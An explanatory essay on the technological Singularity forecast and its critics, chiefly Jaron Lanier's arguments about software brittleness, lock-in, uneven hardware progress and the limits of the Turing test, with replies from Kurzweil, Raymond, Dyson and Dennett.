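# Objections to the Singularity as a Prediction: Jaron Lanier, Jonathan Huebner and Other Critics

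## What the Singularity forecast says and which parts critics deny

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Mathematicians, engineers and science-fiction writers have argued since the 1960s that it will happen, with predicted dates ranging from the late twentieth century to 2045, and in 2026 some heads of AI companies announced that it had begun. Its critics include computer scientists, physicists, philosophers and a co-founder of Microsoft. Some doubt that technology will keep accelerating, others accept that computers will be fast but doubt that they will think, and a few object mainly to the date.

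The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no value, as 1/x has none when x is zero. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958 that they had discussed the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before, though Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines.

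### Three versions of the forecast

In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) described how this might happen. He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then paying many times as much for one with that of a baby, and then a small percentage more for one with that of a baby Newton. They could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

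Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea the form that later writers repeat. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

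This argument does not depend on a trend in hardware, but it is incomplete. If each machine designs a better one, ability keeps rising, but not necessarily fast or far. For example, machines with abilities 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on improve at every step but never reach 2. An explosion requires a further assumption about the size of the steps and the time between them, and much of the later dispute is about that assumption.

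Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the machines Good had described. In his paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he quotes Good's definition and complains that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences. Vinge describes the Singularity as a point past which "our models must be discarded". He argues that once minds greater than ours drive progress, people can no more work out what comes next than animals could have worked out human history. He allowed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces that link people to computers so closely that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Relying largely on the steady improvement in computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if the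 event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who now works at Google, relies much more heavily on curves. The best known is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals (every 24 months in the version Intel's Gordon Moore gave in the mid-1970s). People often use the name loosely for the growth of computing power per dollar. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that this growth is one case of a wider pattern in which technology as a whole advances exponentially, because each advance supplies better tools for making the next. On his account, the integrated circuit is the fifth kind of computing device to sustain the growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and a sixth will take over when integrated circuits reach their limit.

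He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace, he calculates, the next 25 years will bring a century's worth of progress at the 2001 rate, and the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years' worth. Crediting every decade with the rate reached at its end produces these figures: 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 makes 100, and ten decades make 20,460. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, a century's worth of progress takes about 30 years, and the twenty-first century brings about 14,800 years' worth. The correction doesn't hurt his case, since either number would be astonishing, but both depend entirely on the assumed doubling.

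In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity around 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Human-level AI roughly means a machine that passes a demanding version of Turing's test, conversing by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. The Singularity, for Kurzweil, is a merger in which people connect their brains to computers and multiply their intelligence millions of times. He expects this to let them keep up with the change, and he thinks we can say meaningful things about life afterwards. He has therefore largely dropped Vinge's claim that the future after superhuman machines is unpredictable, so a critic who showed that it is quite predictable would refute Vinge but not Kurzweil.

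### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when each doubling takes the same time. In the simplest case of hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and take ten years to reach 2. The exponential one takes another ten years to reach 4, ten more to reach 8, and so on. The hyperbolic one takes five years to reach 4, then two and a half to reach 8, then one and a quarter to reach 16. Including the first ten years, its doubling times add up to 20 years, so it doubles infinitely many times before year 20.

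| Year | Exponential, 2^(t/10) | Hyperbolic, 20/(20 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no value |

Only the hyperbola has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Both curves belong to the family dx/dt = k·x^p, where x is the level of technology, k is a positive constant and p measures how strongly the present level feeds further growth. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, x reaches infinity at a finite date (p = 2 gives the table's right-hand column). If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and although x may still rise without limit, it does not reach infinity at any finite date. Good's verbal argument is compatible with all three cases.

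Kurzweil gives a model in which computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together, these assumptions make W grow at a rate proportional to itself, which is the case p = 1. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, and gets a "double" exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. This growth is faster still but remains finite at every date. He calls the proportionality between V and W conservative, because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. If V rose with the square of W, the same model would yield a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Whether the model predicts such a date therefore depends on the exponent he assumes.

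Kurzweil acknowledges that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor and that exponential growth does not imply infinity. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a particular date, year 20 in the table, but an exponential has no special date, since every stretch of it looks like every other stretch on a different scale. The year 2045 therefore has to come from a judgement about how much machine intelligence, compared with the human kind, would amount to a break in history.

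### The chain of premises

Put together, the three versions yield a chain of six claims.

1. Computer hardware keeps improving at an exponential rate.
2. What machines can do follows from what the hardware can do.
3. Machines reach human-level AI, the full range of intellectual work that a person can do.
4. Machines then improve their successors at an accelerating rate (recursive self-improvement).
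5. All this comes soon, at a date that people can estimate from the trends.
6. It comes whatever people choose.

None of the three writers asserts all six claims in this form. Good's argument requires only human-level machines and the loop of improvement. Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and thinks the software of intelligence will most plausibly come from scanning the human brain in fine detail and copying its design. But he expects the scanners to improve exponentially as well, so ability still follows the general curve indirectly. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and inferred that self-aware machines would probably require hardware well beyond the brain's.

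The claim that the Singularity will come whatever people choose has drawn the most indignation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of Kurzweil, describes his law of accelerating returns as a supposed proof that the event is inevitable. *The Coming Technological Singularity* argues differently and more carefully that if the event can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. This argument depends on rivalry among people, so agreements among the rivals could in principle defeat it. Vinge himself left room for choice about the starting conditions. Kurzweil also leaves room for choice about the outcome, since he thinks the Singularity could threaten human survival if people handle it badly.

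Jaron Lanier is a computer scientist and musician who pioneered virtual reality and founded VPL, an early company in the field. His *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) attacks what he calls cybernetic totalism, a set of beliefs that treats people and reality as patterns of information and culminates in the Singularity. Lanier accepts that hardware improves exponentially but denies that computers become more capable at the same rate, because software does not improve with it. He also denies that the Singularity is inevitable, arguing that whatever happens will be the responsibility of the particular people whose actions bring it about.

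In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked at a US Navy research centre in California, divided the number of important technological developments per year by world population and concluded that this rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 and fallen since. He disputes the law of accelerating returns. If Huebner is right, Kurzweil cannot rely on that law to guarantee a successor to the silicon chip. Good's argument is much less affected, because a machine that designs machines could in principle appear even if human inventiveness per head had been falling for a century and a half.

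Theodore Modis, a physicist who turned to forecasting, denies that the growth is exponential. He argues that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of a logistic curve, which levels off, for an exponential. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, denied that the understanding needed for human-level software would arrive as soon as the hardware. He argued that each step in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, an obstacle he called the complexity brake. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that machines will ever reach the human level, because in their view nobody can model a human mind with the mathematics that computers require. The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether self-improvement would accelerate once machines reached that level, given that improvements tend to get harder to find. In the notation used above, he doubts that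 p is large enough. John Gray, a political philosopher, likens the forecast to apocalyptic myth, in which an event that transforms the world is about to interrupt history. He disputes the expectation that such a break is both near and certain.

### Four ways to reject a forecast

Critics of the Singularity may mean that it is impossible, unlikely, or not coming soon, or that nobody has stated it clearly enough for it to be true or false. People switch between these claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

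Of the critics, Landgrebe and Smith say most plainly that a machine matching the human mind is impossible. Building one would refute them, but continued failure to build one would not prove them right. Their claim also does not cover two of Vinge's routes, through interfaces and through biology, because these start with existing human minds.

A critic can call the Singularity unlikely without denying any single claim in the forecast. Thorstad's objection is of this general kind, since he finds the case for accelerating self-improvement too weak to support the confidence that people place in it. A reader who gave each of the six claims a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all six together a probability of about 26 per cent. This calculation is easy to misuse, because the last two claims concern the date and whether anyone could prevent the event, and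 the event could happen even if they were false. The routes that start from human brains also don't require some of the other claims.

Allen's position that the Singularity will not come soon can easily turn into the position that it will never come. Vinge reported that at a 1992 workshop, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believe, which might leave the hardware short by a factor of ten billion. Kurzweil says that computing power per dollar now doubles about every sixteen months. At that pace, a factor of a thousand takes some 13 years and a factor of ten billion some 44, so he can say that even large errors about the brain shift his dates only a little. This assumes that the doubling continues, and Vinge recognized that it might not. In that case, he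 wrote, people would see hardware performance level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and they would have very powerful machines that never wake up. A large shortfall only delays the Singularity if the doubling continues, but it may be permanent if growth levels off first.

A recent example of the complaint that the prediction is not well formed came after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), by Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, replied that asking whether machines have surpassed people wrongly assumes a single scale of ability. Present systems, they argued, beat nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fail at things any child can do. This is a reasonable objection to loose talk of machines "catching up", but a weaker one to Good's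 definition, which requires a machine to be far better at every intellectual activity. A machine could meet that condition without any common scale for adding the activities up. Riemer and Peter also objected that today's models cannot alter themselves while running, so there is no recursive improvement. But in Good's loop each machine designs the next, and a model that never changed after its training could still help design its successor. The complaint is stronger against softer definitions, such as Kurzweil's "a rupture in the fabric of human history". That phrase specifies no measurement, so two people may look at the same systems in the same month and disagree about whether the rupture has happened.

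Gray's comparison with myth fits none of the four very well. It offers an explanation of why people believe the forecast, but a belief with suspect origins can still be true.

Lanier is harder to classify than the other critics because he judges different parts of the forecast differently. He ridiculed the idea that machines will take over, and he doubted that anyone can show a computer to be sentient. He was more cautious about the link between hardware and ability than his tone suggests. He saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to outpace the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He left open whether those problems come from human error or from the nature of software, and he thought no question mattered more than that question to the future of mankind if the forecasts had any credibility at all.

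## Lanier on why software does not improve as hardware does

In the autumn of 2000, Lanier published *One Half a Manifesto* on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays. He left out the half that would have praised the computer culture he enjoyed. The essay divides cybernetic totalism, which he found among his own colleagues, into six beliefs.

1. Patterns of information, such as computers process, offer the best and deepest way to understand reality.
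2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience is an illusion or an unimportant side effect.
4. Evolution as Darwin described it, or something close to it, explains all creativity and culture better than anything else does.
5. Moore's law will speed up improvement in the quality of information systems as well as in their quantity.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and life and matter will become as easy to change as software supposedly is. This will happen soon, perhaps around 2020, and being human afterwards will be impossible or very different.

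Much of this is philosophy, and Lanier admitted that disputes about it depend partly on taste and faith. But he asked readers to judge one of his objections separately, that the believers confuse the ideal computers of theory with real computers, which behave differently. Harvey Blume, who reviewed the manifesto for The American Prospect in 2001, complained that respondents took it piecemeal and quibbled over practical matters while ignoring its warning against all-embracing theories. Piecemeal is the right way to take it for anyone interested in the forecast, because how good software becomes does not depend on whether people are patterns of information.

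The forecast depends on software because somebody has to write the program that starts machines designing better machines. Lanier saw no evidence that people could write it. He thought believers avoided this difficulty by hoping that software would evolve by itself or trusting that faster hardware would bring better software. He reported that more than a decade of work on evolving software had produced some impressive isolated results but had not improved software in general. In *One Half of an Argument*, his reply to the manifesto, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that merely setting up a huge evolutionary program and waiting would not produce human-level intelligence. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the fifth belief, that faster hardware will bring better software.

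### Problems that grow with the machines

Lanier estimated that computing speed for a given cost doubles about every year and a half. He expected a computer a million times faster than his own to be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years (20 doublings multiply speed by slightly more than a million). But he spoke half-seriously of a "reverse Moore's Law", by which programs become slower and more bloated as processors improve, until they use all the available computing power. He conceded that this was not entirely fair, because speech recognition, translation and large databases had improved.

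Lanier's example is a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990, indexing took about an hour. In 2000, on a laptop that was faster and had more capacity, he had to let the program run overnight.

Part of Lanier's explanation is mathematical: for many tasks, the work grows faster than the amount of data. He gives no figures, so suppose that the old laptop took an hour to index its 10,000 items, and that the new one holds 100 times as many items and has a processor 50 times as fast. The new laptop's indexing time depends on how the number of steps grows with n, the number of items.

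| Steps the task requires | Growth in the work | Time on the new laptop |
|---|---|---|
| n (read each item once) | 100-fold | 2 hours |
| n log n (sort the items) | 150-fold | 3 hours |
| n² (compare every item with every other) | 10,000-fold | 200 hours, or more than eight days |

Lanier writes that doubling the size of a problem usually makes it take much more than twice as long. That is true of tasks whose running time grows as n², where doubling the data quadruples the work. But sorting two million items takes only about 2.1 times as many steps as sorting one million. A well-written indexing program should stay near the top of the table, so a steep increase in running time with problem size probably isn't the only reason his indexing took a night instead of an hour.

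His other explanation is more convincing. The parts of a computer improve at different rates, and the slowest part limits the rest. Lanier says that the capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them. If a new disk holds 100 times as much data but the computer reads it only 10 times as fast, reading the whole disk takes ten times as long, and a better processor makes no difference.

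These two mechanisms slow progress down, but they do not necessarily stop it from being exponential. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, the size of the problem a computer can solve in one night also doubles every 18 months, provided the number of steps grows in proportion to the problem's size, n. If the number of steps grows as n², the size doubles every three years, and if it grows as n³, every four and a half. Progress stops being exponential only when the number of steps grows exponentially, as it does for a program that has to try every possible setting of n switches. Each doubling of speed then lets the program handle only one more switch. Lanier says that the computation required by plenty of problems grows faster than Moore's law, and he is right. But this threatens the Singularity only if making machines more intelligent is one of those problems, and he never argues that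 it is.

Kurzweil answered with the example of the brain. He estimated that its connections work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet it thinks in real time because vast numbers of connections work at once. This is a good reason to believe that human-level intelligence does not require an impossible amount of computation, but it does not help estimate how much a mind ten times as able would need, since nobody has such a mind to examine.

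### Brittleness and lock-in

Lanier's main explanation is that software is brittle. As he puts it, it breaks before it bends. A reader can cope with a misspelled word, but a program with one misspelled name may not run at all. He adds that larger programs contain more old code and need more work to fix subtle incompatibilities between pieces written for different purposes. The number of pairs that might clash grows much faster than the number of pieces, from 45 pairs among 10 pieces to 4,950 among 100.

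He gave a fuller account in *The Gory Antigora*, a 2006 lead essay for Cato Unbound that contrasted software with DNA. He pointed out that all people have different genes but few have serious birth defects, because a small genetic change usually has little or no effect. Natural selection depends on this, since it works by favouring slight improvements. But a small change to a program, he argued, too often causes a crash, from which nobody learns anything.

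The programmer Eric Raymond called this a howler in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006). He wrote that nobody who has seen what a single mutation in the homeobox genes does to a fruit fly can believe that genetics is smooth. These genes control the layout of the body, and a fault in one of them can give the fly legs where its antennae should be. Raymond is right that genes can fail spectacularly, but Lanier had claimed only that they seldom do. The two men disagree about how often random changes ruin organisms and how often they ruin programs, and Raymond's one example cannot settle that.

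Brittleness leads to lock-in. Once other programs depend on a design, changing it means changing them too, so early decisions persist even when they were bad. Lanier's example is the computer file. Until the mid-1980s, some influential people argued against using files because files would be incompatible with one another. Among them were Ted Nelson, who invented linked digital content, and Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project. They preferred one giant field of small data elements. UNIX, Windows and the first Macintosh all used files anyway. Lanier could more easily imagine physicists giving up the photon within a century than computer scientists giving up the file within a thousand years.

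Lanier's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) also uses lock-in to help explain why a 1960s forecast in *Time*, that nobody in America would have to work for a living by 2000, had failed. He suggested that cars and freeways were locked in and did not scale well. Kurzweil replied that if a complex support system necessarily caused lock-in, lock-in should have prevented the Internet from expanding. But the Internet has grown even though parts of it are locked in. Much of its traffic still uses a 1981 addressing scheme that has too few addresses for the machines connected to it. Lock-in preserves early designs, but a system built on poor ones can still grow exponentially for decades. Lock-in would block the Singularity only if some inherited design kept machines from acquiring an ability they needed. Files and command lines, which Lanier also disliked, don't seem to do that.

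Lanier argued that programmers make all this worse because they tend to take shortcuts instead of doing the slow, expensive planning that would help later programmers. Moore's law adds to the pressure, because companies rush out new versions to make use of faster processors. He suspected that some of these failings might persist even if "non-human agents were writing the code". He also blamed the belief in AI itself, arguing that people who expect machines to become brilliant soon will put up with bad software now.

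Some of Lanier's colleagues thought it would be enough for one part of a system to change quickly. They imagined that a neural network (a program that adjusts itself in response to examples) could run on an old operating system such as Linux and grow with Moore's law until it had an insight and rewrote the operating system. Lanier objected that in every known example, a layer that can change fast cannot change much. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer could quickly write a new applet, a small program that runs inside a web page, but it would look much like every other applet.

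This is a generalization from a few cases, and Lanier's own essay contains a counterexample. He mentions nature and nurture in the human mind as another pair of slow and fast layers. Nurture has changed human life enormously while genes have hardly changed, and he notes elsewhere in the essay that people invented the wheel, which evolution had not produced. Kurzweil relied on the same fact when he replied that evolution speeds up. By his count, the first steps of life took billions of years, the main body plans tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide Web only a few. The Web came from culture rather than faster mutation, and culture is a fast layer that has developed very far on top of a slow one.

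In 2000 Lanier was undecided whether to blame programmers or the nature of software, and he later leaned towards a third answer. In *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality of Cats and Apples* (2003), he suspects that the founders of computer science, including Turing and von Neumann, got a few important starting points wrong. His magazine column *Jaron's World* (2007) presents robots and bacteria as models for better software. If the starting points are the problem, people can in principle start again. Lanier had already allowed for this in Cato Unbound, where he wrote that brittle software would greatly dampen any sudden takeoff, but that even his more extravagant scenarios would become possible if somebody found a way to eliminate brittleness. He advised readers not to believe every computer scientist who claimed to have found it.

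### The future Lanier expected instead

Lanier wrote that if the next half century of software resembled the last, computers would not become superintelligent engineers. His forecast runs to about 2050. If Moore's law lasted another 20 or 30 years and software stayed mediocre, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", where looking after computers would occupy almost everyone alive.

Twenty-six years later, most people do not look after computers for a living. The prediction is somewhat more accurate if it includes unpaid work. In Cato Unbound, Lanier complained that every user spends huge and increasing amounts of time on software patches, help desks and similar chores, much of which nobody records as labour. But counting this work makes the prediction hard to check, since nearly everyone with a telephone does a little maintenance, though rarely all day.

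Lanier also expected decades of expensive software trouble in biotechnology. Companies and laboratories were building useful databases and models, but each required data in its own form, and he thought sleep-deprived researchers would go on transferring data between them by hand. He concluded that treatments to prevent ageing would be expensive, and perhaps available only to the very rich. The manifesto names the philosopher Daniel Dennett as a leading cybernetic totalist, but he doubted such treatments too. According to a mailing-list post by Du Pasquier (2002), Dennett replied on Edge that the hope of soon achieving physical immortality by repairing cells was a fantasy that underestimates the complexity of life. He was otherwise unimpressed, and told Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism", but he expected much the same delay, because of biology rather than software.

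### Kurzweil's reply and two responses from Edge

Kurzweil accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", meaning that he judged the future of a field by the difficulties he faced in his own work. Kurzweil's example is the human genome in 1985, when biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it and some thought the rest would take centuries. If output doubles every year from that start, the whole job takes a little over 13 years. The criticism is fair to biochemists who overlooked compound growth, but less fair to Lanier, who accepted compound growth in hardware. The analogy is also limited because a genome has a fixed length, so the remaining work can be measured, while nobody can say what fraction of human-level software existed in 2000.

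Kurzweil measured progress in software by the productivity of programmers. He recalled that teams of three or four people were achieving in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubles about every six years, which amounts to an 18-fold gain in 25 years and fits his recollection reasonably well. He put the doubling time of hardware power per dollar at about one year. With these figures, he concedes more to Lanier than the tone of his reply suggests. Both curves are exponential, as he says, but over 24 years the productivity of programmers would rise 16-fold and hardware power per dollar nearly 17-million-fold, about a million times as much.

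Kurzweil's evidence that software products had improved is harder to interpret. In 1985, speech recognition software cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and required three hours of training. By 2001, a $50 package had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and required five minutes. Some of that gain came from better hardware, and a larger market helped lower the price, so the comparison does not isolate progress in software. Kurzweil also invited Lanier to try doing a day's work on a 15-year-old computer. He argued that programs respond slowly because users always want more functions, and that anyone content with the old functions would soon have no delays. This is a good reply to nostalgia, but it does not address the indexing example, because that program did the same job on more data.

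As an example of reliable software, Kurzweil pointed to the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care, which rarely break down. Lanier had said that making complex software reliable, secure and easy to modify was "essentially impossible", but that people could come close at great expense. Aircraft software fits that description fairly well, because engineers test it at length and cannot change it casually.

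The part of Kurzweil's reply that has aged best is about programs that nobody writes out in full. In his own field, pattern recognition, engineers used self-organizing methods such as neural networks and let the system find its own way of doing the task. Kurzweil argued that such methods can make a system more complex without making it more brittle, and he compared them to the growth of the brain. He estimated that the human genome contains about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, while a description of the brain's connections would take a million times as much. The genome must therefore specify a process that fills in the rest through chance and experience. Even if the estimate is right, such a short specification may be very hard to find, and evolution took billions of years to find this one. Still, the comparison rebuts the assumption that a program as capable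 as a brain must contain an enormous amount of handwritten code.

George Dyson, a historian of technology, drew almost the opposite conclusion from Lanier's complaints. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, reproduced much of Dyson's Edge response for an online humanities discussion group. Dyson recalled that when hardware was the unreliable part of a computer, von Neumann had worked out how to build reliable organisms from unreliable components, and he claimed that lousy code on good hardware is an equivalent case. Von Neumann's remedy was redundancy. If three components each err one time in ten, independently, a majority vote among them errs less than three times in a hundred. But three copies of a faulty program all make the same mistake, so redundancy works for software only to the extent that the programs fail in different ways.

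Dyson went further and praised bad code. He thought crashes and ancient operating systems were pushing computing towards the fault-tolerant method of molecular biology, in which a molecule finds its partner by matching a template rather than by looking up an exact address. Lanier, by contrast, expected brittle software to keep machines stupid.

McCarty also quotes Dennett, who asked whether Lanier thought the totalists' dream was impossible or feared that they might achieve it. Dennett suggested that Lanier believed the totalists were wrong and that their followers would create something else, which would be evil. This reading is reasonable, because in Lanier's essay bad software prevents a robot takeover but also reserves near-immortality for the rich.

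### Trained systems and AI-written code

The AI systems of the 2020s allow a better test of brittleness than anything available in 2000. To make a large neural network, engineers start with millions or billions of numbers set more or less at random, then repeatedly adjust them all slightly in whichever direction reduces the network's errors on a set of examples. This works only if a slightly different number usually yields a slightly different output. Trained networks therefore have, to a large degree, the smoothness that Lanier found in genes but not in software. They can still be fragile in other ways. Since 2013, for instance, researchers have shown that changes too slight for a person to notice can make a network misidentify a picture. But the claim that every small change to software risks disaster is no longer true of all software.

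Kurzweil was right about self-organizing methods, although their success owed little to the detailed copying of the brain that he called his "specific game plan." Besides faster hardware, that success required people to invent new designs, notably the transformer of 2017, on which most present language models rely. Lanier thought Moore's law would need intellectual achievements of this kind, but he did not suggest in his essay that some of them might be less than 20 years away.

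Lanier's argument about fast and slow layers has held up worst. Something like the neural network his colleagues imagined growing inside Linux now exists. Large networks commonly run on Linux machines and write many kinds of programs. They have not replaced Linux, so the slow layer is still slow. But the networks have gone from completing a programmer's line of code to writing whole programs, which is a large change for a fast layer.

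Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that its AI model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. The figure comes from the company that sells Claude, and it does not measure whether the code was good or necessary. Even so, a change of that size in little more than a year is very hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's six-year doubling, let alone with Lanier's claim of stagnation, unless most of the new code is worthless.

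AI-written code has the same brittleness and lock-in as code that people write. A wrong name can still stop it from running, and it depends on the same old operating systems and file formats. These problems do less harm if a machine can find and repair the faults quickly. Lanier's remark about non-human agents also applies, since an AI system told to finish a task quickly may take the same shortcuts as a programmer with a deadline.

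Lanier's point about parts that improve at different rates is his best supported. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI Boosts Worker Productivity*, September 2026).

This could happen if a release requires other work besides coding, done one after the other, and AI speeds up only the coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by 30 per cent when coding originally took about 36 per cent of the time. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent, because the other 64 per cent of the work would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The real cause may be different. People may be writing more code that nobody intends to release, and the missing downloads suggest that users' attention is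 limited. But these are also bottlenecks, and Moore's law has no effect on them because they lie outside the computer.

This limit rises, however, as machines take over more of the work. If AI did 90 per cent of it instantly, output could rise tenfold, and at 99 per cent it could rise a hundredfold. Lanier's bottleneck can therefore keep progress close to a human pace for years and then disappear rather suddenly if machines can learn the last slow tasks.

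## Lanier on how people judge whether a machine is intelligent

People will have to judge whether machines have learned those last slow tasks, and Lanier expected them to judge badly. He argued in the manifesto that people who deal with a weak program often lower themselves to its level and then credit the program with matching them. If many people do this, an announcement that human-level AI has arrived may reflect a change in people rather than in machines.

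Lanier aimed this argument at Turing's test. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the judge that it is the person. If judges could not tell the two apart, he reasoned, they would have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Lanier attributes to Turing the bolder conclusion that the machine would deserve the moral as well as the intellectual standing of a person.

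### Two ways to pass the test

Lanier's argument has four steps.

1. A machine passes when a judge cannot tell it from a person.
2. The difference between the two can disappear because the machine has become more like a person, or because the person has become more like a machine.
3. The judge's failure to tell them apart does not reveal which of these happened.
4. A pass therefore does not show, by itself, that the machine is intelligent.

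Lanier argues that when a machine passes Turing's test, we can't tell whether the machine has become more intelligent or people have become less so, because the test doesn't measure either one independently. The argument is sound, but a pass can still be evidence of intelligence. How much it should count depends on how much less intelligent people have actually become.

Lanier thought people easily lower their standards for judging a machine intelligent. He was certain that a program would soon win the cash prize offered every year in a contest based on Turing's test. He considered the contest a distraction from the miniature Turing tests that people let machines pass whenever they put up with stupid software. His main example is the American credit rating. He wrote that people make themselves stupid so that the rating software will seem smart. They borrow money they do not need because they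 know that the programs respond well to a record of borrowing.

This is an odd sort of Turing test, since nobody mistakes a credit-rating program for a person. But it shows how people can make a program's crude picture of them look accurate by rearranging their lives to fit its categories. Lanier pointed to an epidemic of personal bankruptcies at a time of low unemployment and great prosperity as evidence that the ratings were poor. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because lenders may knowingly lend to people with bad ratings. More importantly, he could criticize the ratings only by setting aside what people thought of the program and looking at what happened to borrowers. Where such a check exists, it matters much less that people make software look better by adapting to it.

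Lanier has since made the same argument about social media. In an interview with the podcast The Creative Process, he said that people on social media let algorithms guide them and become "dumb in the way the algorithms want us to". He also called some AI great and mentioned the discovery of new proteins for medicine. Laboratory tests can show whether a protein works, regardless of how people feel about the program that proposed it, so he evidently does not think that all machine ability depends on the observer's judgment. He is less careful in the manifesto, where he denies that there is any "epistemological difference" between artificial intelligence and the acceptance of badly designed software. The four steps of his argument cannot support that claim, because they show only that human decline might explain a pass, not that it always does.

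### The circle of empathy

Lanier then asked how people should treat machines. He had readers imagine that each person draws a "circle of empathy" around themselves. It contains the things the person thinks deserve empathy, respect and rights, roughly as equals, and leaves out those the person considers less important and less alive. He remarked that liberals hope to widen the circle and conservatives hope to narrow it.

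Many of Lanier's colleagues expected to admit computers to their circle of empathy one day. He compared their attempts to prove that a computer could be sentient with the old attempts to prove that God exists, and he predicted that some new Kant would eventually write a tedious demonstration that such attempts are futile. He concluded that everyone has to draw the circle somewhere, and that where to draw it is ultimately a matter of faith. He left computers outside for practical, aesthetic and political reasons, but acknowledged that his decision ultimately rested on his own faith.

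This admission limits Lanier's case against the Singularity. If nobody can prove whether a computer has an inner life, someone who includes computers in the circle of empathy is no more mistaken than Lanier, who leaves them out. The forecast also doesn't depend on settling that question, because a machine could design better machines than people do even if people refused it all rights.

Some of Lanier's colleagues saw evolution as a progression towards ever greater complexity, from single cells to people and eventually to some computer-based species. Lanier replied that people could only measure the new species by human standards, and that they are poor judges of minds unlike their own. He suggested that anyone who thinks a superintelligent species would be overwhelmingly obvious should "visit a dog show" or a gathering of people who believe that aliens have abducted them.

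People can recognize some kinds of superior ability by their results, without understanding the mind behind them or even knowing whether there is one. Dog owners attribute all kinds of character to their pets, but they can judge fairly reliably whether a dog can herd sheep, because they can see whether the sheep end up in the pen. Likewise, a chess player who cannot follow a program's strategy can see that he has lost. Lanier's warning holds better for abilities that have no such outcome, such as wisdom or good taste. It also applies to both sides of the dispute, because if people cannot tell when a superior mind has arrived, a sceptic cannot be sure that it hasn't.

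### Lanier and Dennett on experience

Lanier's dispute with Dennett is about experience, such as what it is like to see a colour or feel a pain. Lanier recalled debating Dennett and like-minded opponents while the question was still "white hot". They held that people are specialized computers and that it is sentimental to draw a fundamental distinction between the two. When he asked whether they experienced their lives, they typically answered that experience is an illusion that arises because one part of the machine has to model what the rest is doing. Lanier replied that an illusion is itself an experience, so calling experience an illusion does not get rid of it.

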